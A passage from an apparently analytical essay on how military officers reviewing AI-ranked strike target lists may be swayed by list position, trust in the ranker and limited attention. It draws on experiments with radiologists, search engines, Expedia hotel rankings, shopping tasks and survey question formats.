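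When the overlap is large, a person who ignores it can become less accurate with a machine's help. Suppose an analyst has 50 clues, which make her right 76.0% of the time, and a machine has 10, nine of which she also has. By Kong and colleagues' formula, if she treats the machine's evidence as independent and trusts it fully, her accuracy falls to 75.2%. The loss is small because counting some clues twice seldom moves her estimate across 50%. The resulting overconfidence is more dangerous when approval requires high certainty, as with the crates.

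*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports this error among professionals. In the experiment, 227 radiologists assessed chest X-rays with and without predictions from software that had analysed the same images. In the model that best fitted their answers, they treated the software's prediction as independent of their own reading. They also gave it a weight of only 0.26, compared with 0.88 for their own evidence, where 1 means taking the evidence at face value.

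These two errors partly cancel out. With the radiologists' weights, the officer looking at the crates would arrive at about 92%, close to the correct 90%. But he would also arrive at 92% if the software had relied on the intercepted call, although the correct answer would then be 98.8%. Kong and colleagues therefore conclude that some distrust can protect people who overlook overlap. They estimated a similarly low weight on AI evidence, 0.285, for 643 people who answered multiple-choice questions with a chatbot's help.

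In the radiology experiment, AI predictions did not improve radiologists' accuracy on average, though the software alone was more accurate than 78% of them. Predictions helped when they gave a disease a very low probability and did harm when they were uncertain. On a list that runs from near-certain targets to very unlikely ones, the uncertain cases are in the middle. The harm from double counting might therefore be greatest there, and comparing only the top with the bottom would miss it.

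In target review, the software and the officer probably rely on much of the same evidence. In the invented example, the software used drone footage, intercepted calls and old reports, and the officer's file contains images and reports. Double counting can also happen after the officer's review if a commander treats his approval and the software's score as two separate reasons to strike, even if the officer used the score sensibly.

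### When trust also reduces reading

Trust in the ranker may affect whether the officer reads a file, as well as how he judges it, because he may decide that a building ranked number 1 hardly needs checking. Suppose he reads half of the files at the top of the list and approves the rest unread, but reads 95% of the files at the bottom and rejects the rest unread. He applies the same standard to every file he reads, approving 90% of valid targets and 20% of invalid ones. Overall, he then approves 95% of valid targets at the top and 85.5% at the bottom, and 60% of invalid targets at the top and 19% at the bottom.

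His approval rates look much like those of the officer with a lower threshold at the top, but he spends less time there and discriminates less well. His $d'$, calculated from the approval rates, is 1.4 at the top and 1.9 at the bottom. If he is also tired by the end, he might hurry at both ends and read properly only in the middle.

The evidence on whether trust reduces reading is mixed. Meyer and Kuchar describe an early experiment in which people listened for a sound with help from a visual cue. When the cue was highly reliable, they seemed to listen less carefully, even though the sound alone was still better evidence. Another experiment suggested that people may examine a case more closely after an alert. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues found that AI predictions made radiologists about 4% slower, so they don't seem to have used the software to save time. But they were in a study and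 had no explicit time limit. An officer with an hour to read 20 files has more reason to skip some.

### Why a falling approval rate proves nothing

All of these predictions compare valid targets with valid targets, and invalid with invalid. A military log would normally contain only the rulings, and a good ranker puts more valid targets at the top. Suppose that 90% of the buildings at the top are valid and 50% at the bottom. An officer who pays no attention to position, reads everything, and approves 90% of valid targets and 20% of invalid ones will approve

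$$0.9 \times 0.90 + 0.1 \times 0.20 = 83\%$$

of the buildings at the top and

$$0.5 \times 0.90 + 0.5 \times 0.20 = 55\%$$

at the bottom. His approval rate falls by 28 points without any position bias. He is simply right to reject more of the buildings near the bottom.

On the same list, the inattentive officer who approves unread files has the flattest record of the four, with an approval rate that falls only from 84% to 82%. His approvals of invalid targets rise from 24% to 68%, even though his overall record looks even-handed. If he rejected unread files instead, his approval rate would fall from 79% to 22%. The rate for the officer who trusts the ranker, with equal error costs, falls from 96% to 50%. A steep fall can therefore come from good judgement, trust or neglect.

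An experiment could avoid this problem by putting buildings of known validity in random positions. Telling some officers that the order is random would help to separate trust from limited attention, because an officer who tires by number 15 will still tire, but one who relied on the rank will have no reason to keep relying on it. If the gradient disappears among the officers who were told, trust is the likely cause. If some of it remains, trust could still be responsible, since people in the studies that Meyer and Kuchar reviewed kept responding to worthless warnings.

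If the screen lets an officer stop early, the examination probability is zero for every target below the point where he stops. With a random order, he may go further down the list if he stops once he has found enough good targets, but he won't if he stops because he is out of time. On a screen that requires 20 rulings, an officer who would have stopped early instead gives the remaining targets limited attention.

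The table shows the predicted approval rates from the top of the list to the bottom, for buildings of known validity that officers review in list order. It leaves out context effects from neighbouring files.

| Mechanism | Approval of valid targets | Approval of invalid targets | Time per item | Effect of announcing a random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No position bias | Level | Level | Level | None |
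| Stopping early, blanks count as "no" | Falls to zero | Falls to zero | Falls to zero | None if time ran out; a later stop if the officer had found enough |
| Limited attention, unread files rejected | Falls | Falls | Falls | Little or none |
| Limited attention, unread files approved | Rises slightly | Rises steeply | Falls | Little or none |
| Limited attention, guesses on unread files | Falls | Rises | Falls | Little or none |
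| Trust in the ranker, every file read | Falls, mostly when wrong approvals are costly | Falls, mostly when wrong approvals are cheap | About level | Gradient shrinks or disappears |
| Trust in the ranker, fewer files read at the top | Falls slightly | Falls steeply | Rises | Gradient shrinks or disappears; reading time evens out |
| Trust in the whole list | Level and high | Level and high | Level, possibly short | Little, if officers still trust the selection |

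## Experiments in which people choose from a reordered list

Ordinary logs tend to exaggerate position bias because good items usually rank high, so researchers reorder the list instead. *Measurement and applications of position bias in a marketplace search engine* describes an experiment on a site where customers look for professionals to contact. When the company randomised the order of its results, it found a large position bias, but a much smaller one than it had estimated from earlier logs.

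Several reordering experiments also record what people looked at or opened, so researchers can examine whether position changed their attention or their judgement.

### Swapping and reversing search results

In *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations* (2007), Joachims, Granka and colleagues extended the 2005 study that used the term "trust bias". They asked 34 Cornell undergraduates to answer ten questions with Google, such as who discovered the first modern antibiotic, and got usable eye-tracking data from 29 of them. The students looked at the first two results about equally often but clicked the first much more. They may have trusted Google's ranking, or Google may have put the better result first.

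To find out, the researchers split another 22 students into three groups. One group saw Google's order, another saw the top two results swapped, and the third saw the whole page in reverse. None of the students suspected that any results had been reordered. Separate judges then compared how promising the results' descriptions looked. The table combines the original and swapped pages and counts those on which a student clicked exactly one of the top two results.

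| Judges' view of the top two results | Student clicked only the first | Student clicked only the second |
|---|---|---|
| First looked more promising | 34 | 2 |
| Equally promising | 20 | 4 |
| Second looked more promising | 15 | 9 |

The students usually clicked the first result even when the judges preferred the second. Without position bias, the middle row should be close to 12 and 12, and the bottom row should look like the top row with its numbers swapped.

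The students may have trusted Google, as Joachims and colleagues suggested, but people who stop at the first result that seems good enough would produce a similar table. In the original group of 34, students who clicked the first result had looked at the second beforehand only 57% of the time. The eye tracker missed some looks, but many of these students probably never compared the two results.

The clicks are also weak evidence of whether students would have rejected the second result. Students clicked both of the top two results on only six of the 199 pages. If they had been asked to approve or reject each result, they might have approved both on some of the 15 pages in the bottom row where they clicked only the first.

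Students did notice when the ranking was bad. On reversed pages, they looked further down, and the average position of their clicks moved from 2.7 to 4.0. They also clicked on somewhat less promising results than students who saw the normal order. Joachims and colleagues took this as a sign of a context effect, in which the quality of the surrounding results affects what people click. But a reversed page contains the same ten results, so a remaining preference for top positions would also lead people to click on worse ones.

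### A replication with weaker trust

*In Google We Trust* (Pan and colleagues, 2007) used the same normal, swapped and reversed conditions. According to Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski, in *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*, its college student participants strongly favoured high positions, even when the results there were useless for the task. Pan and Joachims co-authored both 2007 papers, and the designs match, so the papers are not fully independent evidence.

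Schultheiß and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2016 with 25 students at a German university. Each student did ten search tasks of up to three minutes each, and then rated the relevance of every result from 0 to 100. Google's top result received about 80% of first clicks when it was in first place, about 55% when it was in second, and about 50% when it was in tenth.

These figures suggest that both position and relevance mattered. The same result lost more than a third of its clicks when it moved to the bottom. It still received half of the first clicks, although no student in the normal group chose anything from the bottom half of the page. In the statistical analysis, position influenced where students looked more than relevance did, but relevance had much more influence on what they clicked.

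The study may not show that people had come to trust Google less. Each group had only about eight students, and most were studying library and information management or something similar, so they may have learned to be sceptical of search results. They also rated relevance after doing the task. A student who had clicked a result and found the answer there might have rated it higher for that reason, which would make relevance look more influential than it was. Schultheiß and colleagues consider the students' own ratings better than those of the outside judges that Pan and colleagues used. They may be right, but outside judges don't know what the student clicked.

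The students who saw reversed pages spent 38 seconds looking at the results, while those who saw the normal order spent 17. The first group evidently responded to poor results at the top by reading more. An officer who found three weak files at the top of a target list might also read more, but only if he noticed that they were weak.

### Moving the best result down the page

Guan and Cutrell (2007), in *An Eye Tracking Study of the Effect of Target Rank*, put the best result for each task in one of six positions and recorded whether people looked at it and whether they clicked it. The 18 participants had to find a particular website in some tasks and a piece of information in others. Each participant saw each combination of task type and position once, so the percentages in the paper can be converted to numbers of people out of 18.

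| Position of best result | Website task: looked | Website task: clicked | Information task: looked | Information task: clicked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 14 | 17 | 16 |
| 2 | 16 | 15 | 17 | 6 |
| 4 | 13 | 7 | 16 | 3 |
| 5 | 10 | 6 | 8 | 3 |
| 7 | 10 | 6 | 7 | 1 |
| 8 | 10 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

Much of the drop in clicks towards the bottom of the list came from people not looking there. But in the information task, clicks fell sharply higher up the list, where people were still looking. When the best result was fourth, sixteen people looked at it, almost as many as when it was first, but only three clicked it.

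Guan and Cutrell thought that people with an information task trusted the search engine enough to try the top results, even when those seemed less relevant. That is plausible, but trying the top result first also takes little effort. The other results came from a real search engine and may have looked reasonable, and a wrong click wasted only a few seconds. A person could think the fourth result was good and still click the first one before trying it. In the table, that person is counted as someone who saw the best result and passed it over.

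Abualsaud and Smucker (2019), in *Patterns of Search Result Examination*, removed most of this competition. On ten of the 12 tasks in their experiment, the first page of results contained one relevant result and nine obviously irrelevant ones. The relevant result appeared at each rank from 1 to 10 in turn. Of the 24 people who used a desktop computer, 79% clicked it when it was first and 21% when it was tenth.

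Nearly all of that difference came from attention. When people looked at the relevant result for at least a second, they clicked it 88% of the time (106 of 120 cases). This rate did not fall further down the list; it was about 70% in first place and close to 100% in tenth. When people looked at the result for less than a fifth of a second, or not at all, they clicked it in one of 75 cases and usually typed a new query instead.

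A long look can result from interest as well as lead to a click, so the 88% is probably a bit high. In the 45 cases where people looked for between a fifth of a second and a second, they clicked the relevant result 26 times, or 58%. But Abualsaud and Smucker report a similar pattern across ranks when they count every look of at least a fifth of a second.

On another task, all ten results were irrelevant, and 22 of the 24 desktop users clicked nothing and searched again. This suggests that trust in the ranker is not enough to make people accept a bad item at the top. The task was one of the few cases in the search experiments where people could easily reject the whole list.

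The two experiments' findings conflict less than they seem to. Abualsaud and Smucker made the irrelevant results easy to spot, and they don't dispute that people favour higher results when several are relevant. Trust that lowers a person's threshold should have little effect when the evidence is clear, because few items are close to the threshold. It should have more effect when the evidence is unclear, as with a blurred photograph of a shed. The 88% is therefore weak evidence about target files that are hard to judge, though it is good evidence about easy ones.

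People's expectations also affected how far they read. Abualsaud and Smucker had assessors sort the queries into strong and weak ones. One weak query was "holes novel", from someone who wanted the publication date of Louis Sachar's *Holes*. The 13 people who generally read less examined an average of 3.1 results after a weak query and 4.1 after a strong one. They seem to have given up sooner when they expected a poor list. Someone who must rule on every item can't stop early, but could put less effort into each file on a list they think is bad.

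### Looking at a result without reading it

Eye tracking can show that a person's eyes stopped on a result, but the person may have taken in very little of it. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2014), in *From Skimming to Reading*, compared eye-tracking records with searchers' reports of what they had read. The searchers did not report reading 45.8% of the results their eyes had stopped on. Some searchers may have forgotten results they had read, but Liu and colleagues concluded that people often skim a result before deciding whether to read it.

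Researchers can mistake inattention for trust. If a person's eyes pass over a good result in fourth place and she doesn't click it, a researcher might infer that she read it and preferred the ranker's choice, when she never read it. Guan and Cutrell found that people spent less time looking at the best result when it was lower on the page, so skimming may explain part of the apparent trust effect in their experiment. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because looking times fell at the same rate in both kinds of task, while clicks fell much more in the information task.

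Target review has the same problem on a larger scale. Software can record that an officer had a file open for 40 seconds, and an eye tracker could record that he looked at the photograph, but neither record would show that he considered whether the target was a civilian building, such as a bakery.

### What hotel customers open and what they book

*The Power of Rankings* (Ursu, 2016) uses data from an experiment at the travel site Expedia. For eight months, Expedia showed hotels to some customers in its usual order and to others in random order. The data cover 166,036 searches. Under the random order, customers opened a hotel's page more often when it was near the top. Once they had opened it, its position made no difference to whether they booked. Hospitality Net, a trade news site, describes the same finding in the version Ursu later published in *Marketing Science*.

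Under Expedia's usual order, customers who opened a hotel were more likely to book it if it ranked high. This difference did not appear under the random order, so Ursu attributes it to Expedia placing better hotels higher. On average, the effect of one position on what customers opened was worth $2.64, whereas some earlier estimates made without random orders were as high as $35.

Booking a hotel after opening its page is the closest thing in click data to approving a target after reading its file, because the customer has the evidence in view when she decides. When she clicks on a search result, she is only deciding to look at that evidence. She can also leave without booking, and she has some reason to read carefully because a bad booking costs her money.

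*Heterogeneous Position Effects and the Power of Rankings* (Greminger, 2022) analysed 51,510 of the searches with a random order. Every search had at least one click and the average was 1.14, so at least 85% of customers clicked on exactly one hotel. They then decided whether to book it, much as an officer decides whether to approve a target.

On the face of it, Ursu's result counts against the idea that trust in the ranker distorts people's judgement of evidence they have read. The customers did not know that the order was random. If they thought that Expedia put better hotels first, that belief could have influenced their bookings, but there is no sign that it did.

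Booking a hotel differs from approving a target, though. A hotel customer knows her own tastes better than Expedia does, so once she has seen a hotel's photographs and price, she learns little more from its rank. An officer can't tell by introspection whether a building contains weapons, and the ranker may have evidence that he lacks. Bookings were also much rarer than clicks. About 8% of the searches in Greminger's sample ended in a booking, or roughly 4,100 bookings across more than 30 positions, so a modest effect on bookings would be easier to miss than one on clicks.

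### The problem of who opens the low-ranked hotels

The random order ensures that hotels in first place are as good, on average, as hotels in twentieth place. But the hotels that customers open may still differ by position, and so may the customers who open them. Someone who scrolls to the twentieth hotel and opens it may be unusually determined to book a room, which would raise the booking rate at the bottom of the list.

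This could hide a real effect of trust. Suppose 100 people open a hotel's page when it is near the top of the list. Seventy-five are only browsing and never book. The other 25 are serious, and 40% of them book, which makes ten bookings. When the hotel is near the bottom, only 20 people open its page, ten browsing and ten serious. If the low position makes the serious customers doubt the hotel, so that only 20% of them book, there are two bookings. The booking rate after opening is 10% in both positions, although the low position has halved a serious customer's chance of booking.

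The hotels that people open can differ in the same way. Customers see the price, star rating and review score before they click. If they expect less from hotels lower down, they may open one only when these details look especially good, and a hotel with a low price and a high score is more likely to be booked. But selection could also lower the booking rate, since some people scroll a long way down because they are hard to please. Without knowing which kind of selection is stronger, it is hard to say whether Ursu's flat booking rate understates or overstates the effect of position on judgement.

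Greminger notes that the data contain no searches without a click and too many with a booking, but these problems matter less here. Searches without a click contain no opened hotels, so leaving them out doesn't affect the share of opened hotels that are booked. Including too many bookings raises that share, but it should do so at every position and is unlikely to make a falling rate look level.

A researcher could solve the selection problem by randomly choosing which hotels each customer has to open. Item-by-item approval comes close to this if reviewers read every file, including the unpromising ones at the bottom. If reviewers rule on some files without opening them, an analyst who studied only the opened files would have the same selection problem as Ursu.

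Greminger also found that position had a larger effect on clicks for cheap hotels and for those with other desirable features. This pattern would arise if fewer people looked at hotels lower in the list. If the share of people who look at a hotel falls from 100% to 25%, a hotel that appeals to 40% of those who see it loses 30 percentage points of clicks, while one that appeals to 8% loses six. Greminger offers a similar explanation, that customers stop scrolling before they reach the lower positions. If officers rejected whatever they hadn't read, the targets with the strongest files would likewise lose the most approvals.

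### Telling people that the order is random

Fong, Natan and Pantle (2024), in *Consumer Inferences from Product Rankings*, separated trust in the order from the effort of reading down a list by telling some people that the order meant nothing. In their first experiment, 961 people each did ten rounds of an artificial shopping task, choosing one of ten products in each round. Each product came with two bonuses, paid in points that were worth a little money. The first bonus averaged 20 points and was shown on the list. The second averaged 40 points, and seeing it required a click that cost one point. The visible bonus did not predict the hidden one.

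The 961 people were in three groups.

- For 314 people, the ranking was informative. Products with large hidden bonuses tended to be near the top, but nobody told the participants so.
- For 330 people, the order was random, and again nobody told them.
- For 317 people, the order was random and the instructions said so.

People in the last group had no reason to expect the top product to be better than the bottom one, so if they still favoured the top, the cause had to be effort, attention or habit. Any extra preference for the top among people given the informative ranking could then be attributed to trust in the ranker.

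All three groups favoured products near the top. Fong and colleagues measured this by comparing the effect of rank with the effect of the visible bonus. With the informative ranking, moving a product down one place reduced people's chance of opening it by as much as taking away 0.55 points of visible bonus. In both random groups, the figure was 0.3 points. By subtraction, a bit less than half of the effect under the informative ranking came from trust in the ranking, and the rest would have occurred even with a random one.

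The 0.3 points are interesting because clicking the tenth product took as little effort as clicking the first. Fong, Natan and Pantle mention in their *Online Appendix to Consumer Inferences from Product Rankings* that all ten products fitted on a standard screen without scrolling. People who knew that the order was random still started near the top often enough to give up visible points, presumably because that is where they start reading.

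The 2024 paper also contains a statistical model in which beliefs about the ranking account for 65% of the gap between first and tenth place under the informative ranking, and the effort of searching accounts for 35%. The 65% share for trust in the ranking is larger than the share calculated by subtraction. Fong and colleagues left this model out of the later version of the paper, so the 65% deserves less weight than the raw difference between the groups.

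### How people learned to trust the ranking

In the first round, the three groups behaved alike. People with the informative ranking developed their extra preference for the top products only as they found that those products paid well. The two random groups did not differ at any stage, so people don't seem to have carried over a belief in rankings from ordinary online shopping. Frequent online shoppers did not differ from other people in this respect.

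The participants learned slowly, considering how good the ranking was. Given how the researchers sorted the products, the hidden bonus should have averaged about 57 points in first place and 23 in tenth, a drop of nearly four points per place. Someone who understood this would have treated a one-place rise as worth about four points of visible bonus. The participants treated it as worth 0.55 points, and more than half of that did not come from trust in the ranking. Opening and taking the first product every time would have earned about 76 points a round, while the participants averaged 68.

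In this experiment, people trusted a very good ranking far too little, even though they saw how good each product was as soon as they clicked it. Officers get slower feedback, if any. But no supervisor told the participants that the software was accurate, and an officer might start with much more trust than experience alone would give him.

In a second experiment, people who found a large hidden bonus in one position were more likely to open that position in the next round, but no more likely to open the positions next to it. They seem to have learned that certain places on the screen held large bonuses, but not that someone had sorted the list.

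The second experiment involved 3,533 people, 20 products and 15 rounds. For some participants, the ranking was informative for ten rounds and then became random without warning. In the eleventh round, these participants were as likely to open the first product as people whose ranking was still informative, and about 50% more likely than people who had known from the start that the order was random. They adjusted over the following rounds, opening more products when the first ones disappointed them.

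For others, the two worst products moved to the top of the list after five or ten rounds. Fong and colleagues estimated that this reduced people's surplus by 0.84% when they allowed for learning, and predicted a 3.3% loss when they treated the whole preference for the top as a fixed search cost. Learned trust in a ranking can therefore fade when the ranking gets worse, at least if people can see the results of their choices. A preference for the top that comes from habit or effort would presumably persist.

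People were poor at reporting how they used the ranking. Their clicks differed depending on whether the ranking had been informative, but when Fong and colleagues asked them at the end what hidden bonuses they expected in different positions, their answers were much the same in both cases. The question may have been confusing, or the reward for a correct answer too small. Still, an army would be unwise to depend on asking its officers whether they relied on a target's position in the list.

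### Why a secret shuffle can't separate trust from effort

When a company randomises its results without telling anyone, high-ranked items are no longer better than low-ranked ones, but customers still believe they are. They may open the top item because it is easy to reach or because they expect it to be good, and both reasons lead to the same click. *Consumer Inferences from Product Rankings*, later accepted by *Management Science*, also concludes that short-term randomisation alone does not separate the two reasons.

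The secret and announced random orders gave the same results in the first experiment, but those participants were new to the list. Many Expedia customers had probably used the site before, which makes them more like the people in the second experiment whose informative ranking had just become random.

This weakens Ursu's explanation of why customers opened the top hotels. Ursu argues that a high rank leads customers to open a hotel by making it easier to find, not by changing what they expect of it. The argument depends on advertisements for unnamed, discounted hotels, which Expedia inserted at certain places in the list. An advertisement pushes the hotels below it down one place but gives customers no information about their quality. Customers opened these hotels less often when the advertisement was present, so Ursu concluded that the extra effort of finding them was the cause.

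That conclusion assumes that customers allow for the advertisement when they judge a hotel by its position. If a customer goes only by where the hotel appears on her screen, the advertisement makes it look worse as well as harder to reach. This is a real possibility, because people in the second shopping experiment seemed to learn about particular places on the screen. Ursu's test is still some evidence that effort matters, since a customer who counted only the hotels would have had no reason to think less of those the advertisement had moved.

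The finding about bookings is stronger. Customers didn't know the order had been shuffled, which makes it hard to measure effort alone but helps test whether trust affects people after they have read the evidence, because they kept whatever trust they had. The finding is still uncertain because of the selection of people and hotels, and telling customers the order was random would not have fixed that.

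### From choosing to approving

In the artificial shopping task, choosing among opened products is the equivalent of booking after opening. In rounds where people opened at least two products, 93% of the time they picked the most valuable one they had opened. Position had a large effect on what they opened, but it can have had little effect on how they used the complete information inside. This fits Ursu's result, but the test was easy because an opened product displayed its exact value and left nothing for trust to influence, whereas a target file usually leaves more room for doubt.

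It can be unclear which search results are better, and in the experiments that used them, people passed over better results that they had looked at. But those results were competing for a small number of clicks. None of these experiments combines ambiguous evidence, careful reading and freedom to approve any number of items, which are the conditions under which trust in the ranking would have to influence a conscientious officer.

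The experiments are more informative about attention, but only until a person stops reading. Suppose an officer's chance of reading a file fell with its position as attention did in Guan and Cutrell's information task, from 94% in first place to 22% in eighth, and that he approved 90% of the valid targets whose files he read. His approval rate for a valid target in eighth place would be 20% if he rejected unread files and 98% if he approved them. Choice experiments can't narrow that range, because an item that nobody looks at goes unchosen. They may also exaggerate the fall in attention, since people who were free to stop had no reason to read on.

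Higher stakes don't necessarily remove position bias. When Fong and colleagues made searching about four times as rewarding, people opened more products but favoured the top of the list as much as before. This suggests that people taking more care can read more without changing where they begin. The rewards were still only a few cents, though, so it would be rash to extend the result to decisions about air strikes.

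Their task would be fairly easy to adapt to approvals. Participants could accept or reject each of the ten products, earning a product's value minus 60 points for each one they accepted. An average product is worth 60 points, so someone who knew only that an unopened product's visible bonus was average would have no reason to prefer either answer. Decisions on unopened products would then reveal each person's default. People who had learned to trust the informative ranking should accept unopened products at the top and reject unopened ones at the bottom. That difference should disappear in the group that knew the order was random. If opening a product revealed only a rough estimate of its hidden bonus, the experiment could also measure whether people accepted products at the top of the list on weaker evidence.

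## Survey experiments that swap a checklist for yes-or-no answers

Survey researchers have given people the same list of items, but randomly assigned some to tick all that apply and others to answer yes or no to each. Any reliable difference in the answers therefore comes from the format. If people favour the top of a checklist because they stop reading early, that preference should shrink when they have to answer every item.

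### Fast answers to checklists

Smyth and colleagues made 16 of these comparisons in two web surveys and a paper survey of students at Washington State University. Each question had 9 to 15 options, such as sports the student followed or things the student owned. On average, students ticked 4.1 options on a checklist and said yes to 5.0 in the yes-or-no version. The difference was statistically significant in 15 of the 16 comparisons. In the web surveys, students spent about two and a half times as long on the yes-or-no questions.

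To test for position bias, the researchers reversed the order of the options for some students. In eight of ten checklist questions, students who took no longer than average were significantly more likely to tick an option when it was among the first three than among the last three. Among slower students, only one question showed this pattern. The slower students also ticked more options, an average of 5.6 compared with 3.7 for the others.

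Smyth and colleagues take this as a sign that hurried students stopped early, but the students chose their own speed. Someone who follows nine sports has more boxes to tick than someone who follows two, so a long answer time may result from ticking more options. The paper reports position effects only for the checklists, so it doesn't show whether yes-or-no questions removed them.

Stern, Bilgen and Rookey (2012), in *Toward Understanding Response Sequence in Check-All-That-Apply Web Survey Questions*, examined click records from one of the same surveys. When the options were in a single column, 82% to 85% of students ticked their first two answers from top to bottom. Most people evidently work down a checklist, although we can't tell from the order of their ticks where they stopped reading.

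### First and last items in Pew's surveys

Lau and Kennedy, of the Pew Research Center, compared position effects in checklists and yes-or-no questions. They took the share of people who ticked or said yes to whichever item came first and subtracted the share who did so for whichever item came last.

In 2017, Pew asked 4,867 US adults which of several personal traits, such as "honor and duty are my core values", described them well. On the checklist, the first trait had an advantage of 14.4 percentage points over the last. In the yes-or-no version, that advantage disappeared (−1.4 points). Taken alone, this would be good evidence that position bias goes away when people have to answer every item.

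Pew did not find the same result in its other tests. In 2018, 4,581 adults saw two lists of six unpleasant events. For one list, they reported what had happened to them or to someone in their family, such as losing a home to foreclosure. The first event had an advantage of 6.6 points on the checklist and 6.4 in the yes-or-no version. For the other list, they reported only what had happened to them personally, and the advantages were 2.6 and 2.2 points. For a list of political traits, the effect was close to zero in both formats.

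Only about half of each sample saw each format, so a difference of two or three points could easily be chance, but a difference of six points probably isn't. The answers about family events are therefore evidence that people can favour the top of a list even when they must answer every item. Six short items would hardly tire anyone, so tiredness may not be the cause. Perhaps people search their memories harder for the first event than for the sixth.

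Lau and Kennedy also reviewed 21 Pew surveys, which contained 40 checklist questions and 25 sets of yes-or-no questions. The first item's average advantage was 3 points on checklists and 0 in yes-or-no form. In most of these surveys, everyone got the same format, so the gap could come from differences in topic or list length. The 21 surveys also include the experiments above, so this comparison doesn't independently confirm those results.

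### Yes answers that become more common down the list

Thomas and Klein (2006), in *Merely Incidental?*, ran five web experiments on what people had done, bought or owned. In the yes-or-no version, respondents had to answer every row before continuing, much as an officer has to rule on all 20 buildings on a screen. The researchers recorded the order of the items in three of the experiments.

One of these, on purchases at convenience stores, used lists of 5 to 20 products and found no reliable effect of position in either format. The table gives results from the other two, along with Pew's. Each figure is the first item's endorsement rate minus the last item's, in percentage points, so a positive figure means people endorsed the first item more often.

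| Items | Experiment | Checklist | Yes-or-no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal traits | Lau and Kennedy | 14.4 | −1.4 |
| Events in the family | Lau and Kennedy | 6.6 | 6.4 |
| Events in one's own life | Lau and Kennedy | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Foods used, list of five | Thomas and Klein | 9.1 | 3.0 |
| Foods used, list of ten | Thomas and Klein | 4.3 | 3.2 |
| Products consumed on the move | Thomas and Klein | −0.9 | −5.4 |

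The results are mixed. *Comparing the Rate-All-That-Apply and Rate-All-Statements Question Formats across Five Countries*, a paper on consumer research, says that items at the top of a list gain no advantage when the questions are yes-or-no, but the results for family events and foods count against that.

The last row comes from by far the largest experiment, with 25,800 people in eight countries. They said whether they consumed each of five kinds of product, such as packaged snacks, more than once a week while on the move. In the yes-or-no version, 55.6% said yes to whichever product came first and 61.0% to whichever came fifth. The rate was higher in fifth place than in first in all eight countries, with gaps ranging from 2.5 points in Australia to 8.8 in Germany. On the checklist, the rate was about the same in both places.

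The approval rate would also rise if an officer started approving files without reading them, but it seems unlikely that many survey respondents stopped reading within five items. Half of the rise came between the first product and the second. People may have been unsure how broadly to interpret "on the move" and said yes more readily once they had answered one item. Whatever the cause, whether earlier or later items are chosen more often on a checklist is a poor guide to which will get more approvals when people answer every item.

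The convenience-store experiment also suggests that people can pay less attention to a list without favouring the items at the top. When the checklist had more than five products, people ticked fewer of the same five core products, an average of 2.04 instead of 2.28. In the yes-or-no version, list length made no significant difference. People with long checklists seem to have missed some products that applied to them, but these were not concentrated at the bottom. People may have scanned the list for familiar names instead of reading down it.

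### Deeper thought or a habit of saying yes

The rise in yes answers is much more consistent than the effect of position. *Yes–no answers versus check-all in self-administered modes* (Callegaro, Murakami and colleagues, 2015) combined the available experiments and found that yes-or-no questions increased endorsement by a factor of 1.42. Most researchers attribute this to deeper thought about each item. Callegaro and colleagues suggest that acquiescence, the habit of saying yes, may explain some or all of it.

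The difference would matter a great deal in target review. Suppose an officer with a tick-list approves 10 of the 20 buildings, all of them weapons stores, and a yes-or-no screen would raise his approvals by the same factor, to about 14. If the screen made him read more carefully, the extra four could all be weapons stores he had overlooked. But if he approved the extra four out of habit, an average of 1.6 would be civilian, because the ten remaining buildings include the bakery and the three homes.

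Smyth and colleagues' timings support the idea that yes-or-no questions make people think more deeply, though some of the extra time goes on clicking. In Thomas and Klein's experiment on kitchen appliances, people took 11.6 seconds longer to answer yes or no to 14 items than to complete a checklist. They also had to make about eight more clicks, so the extra time was roughly one and a half seconds per extra click, which leaves little time for more thought. The difference in Smyth and colleagues' surveys was larger, and clicking probably can't account for all of it.

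Lau and Kennedy argue that the yes-or-no answers about unpleasant events were more accurate, because endorsement was 8 points higher on average and people are more likely to hide an addiction or a bankruptcy than to invent one. Pew now uses yes-or-no questions in its online surveys whenever it can. Their argument is sound for embarrassing events, but the largest gap was for being overcharged by a mechanic or home repairman, which 52% reported in the yes-or-no version and 36% on the checklist. Few people would be ashamed of that, and whether a bill was too high is partly a matter of opinion.

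Smyth and colleagues tested for yes-saying by adding a third answer, "neutral" or "don't know", to two questions. If undecided students had been saying yes to be agreeable, some should have switched to the new answer. The share of yes answers did not fall, and on the question about sports, the "neutral" answers came mostly from students who would otherwise have said no. But a student who feels neutral about a sport is not really a fan of it, so "no" was the natural answer. The test is less informative about questions where an undecided person could defend either answer.

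Nicolaas, Campanelli and colleagues (2015), in *Revisiting “yes/no” versus “check all that apply”*, repeated the comparison with a random sample of British adults and two lists of eight opinions. One list covered ways to reduce poverty and the other what people liked about their neighbourhood. Yes-or-no questions raised endorsement by an average of 25 points on the first list and 23 on the second.

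This study did not reproduce Smyth and colleagues' other evidence for deeper thought. People who took longer than average over the poverty checklist still ticked only 3.7 items, whereas people with yes-or-no questions endorsed 5.3. Fast respondents were no more likely than slow ones to tick only items from the top half of a checklist. The second result is weaker because the lists were shorter than most of Smyth and colleagues' and the researchers did not reverse the order of the items.

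Nicolaas and colleagues also interviewed 37 participants about how they had chosen their answers to the poverty questions. Almost all the careless answers were yeses. One person said, "To tell you the truth, I just clicked it." People who had thought about a question and remained undecided also said yes more often than no. However, the researchers had planned half of the interviews for people who had earlier agreed with opposite statements, and who were therefore the most likely to say yes by habit.

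### How many people say yes to everything

Few British respondents in Thomas and Klein's appliance experiment could have said yes to every item. Only 1.7% of those given the yes-or-no version said they owned a raclette maker, a device for melting cheese at the table, and anyone who said yes to all 14 appliances would be among them. Such a small group could raise the average endorsement rate by only about one point, but the yes-or-no version raised it by nearly five. The share who said they owned a "multi-cooker", a much vaguer term, rose from 13.8% with the checklist to 25.8% with the yes-or-no version. People may have thought harder about what counted as one, or leaned towards yes when they weren't sure.

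On an opinion question in the British checklist, 5% of people ticked stronger trade union rights as an effective way to reduce poverty, but 26% said yes when asked about it on its own. Some of this gap could be yes-saying. People may also have ticked only the best ideas on the checklist, but considered whether each idea would help at all when answering yes or no. If so, the items on a checklist still compete to some extent, even though people may tick as many as they like. An officer with a tick-list might likewise approve only the strongest files, but apply a lower standard when asked about each one separately.

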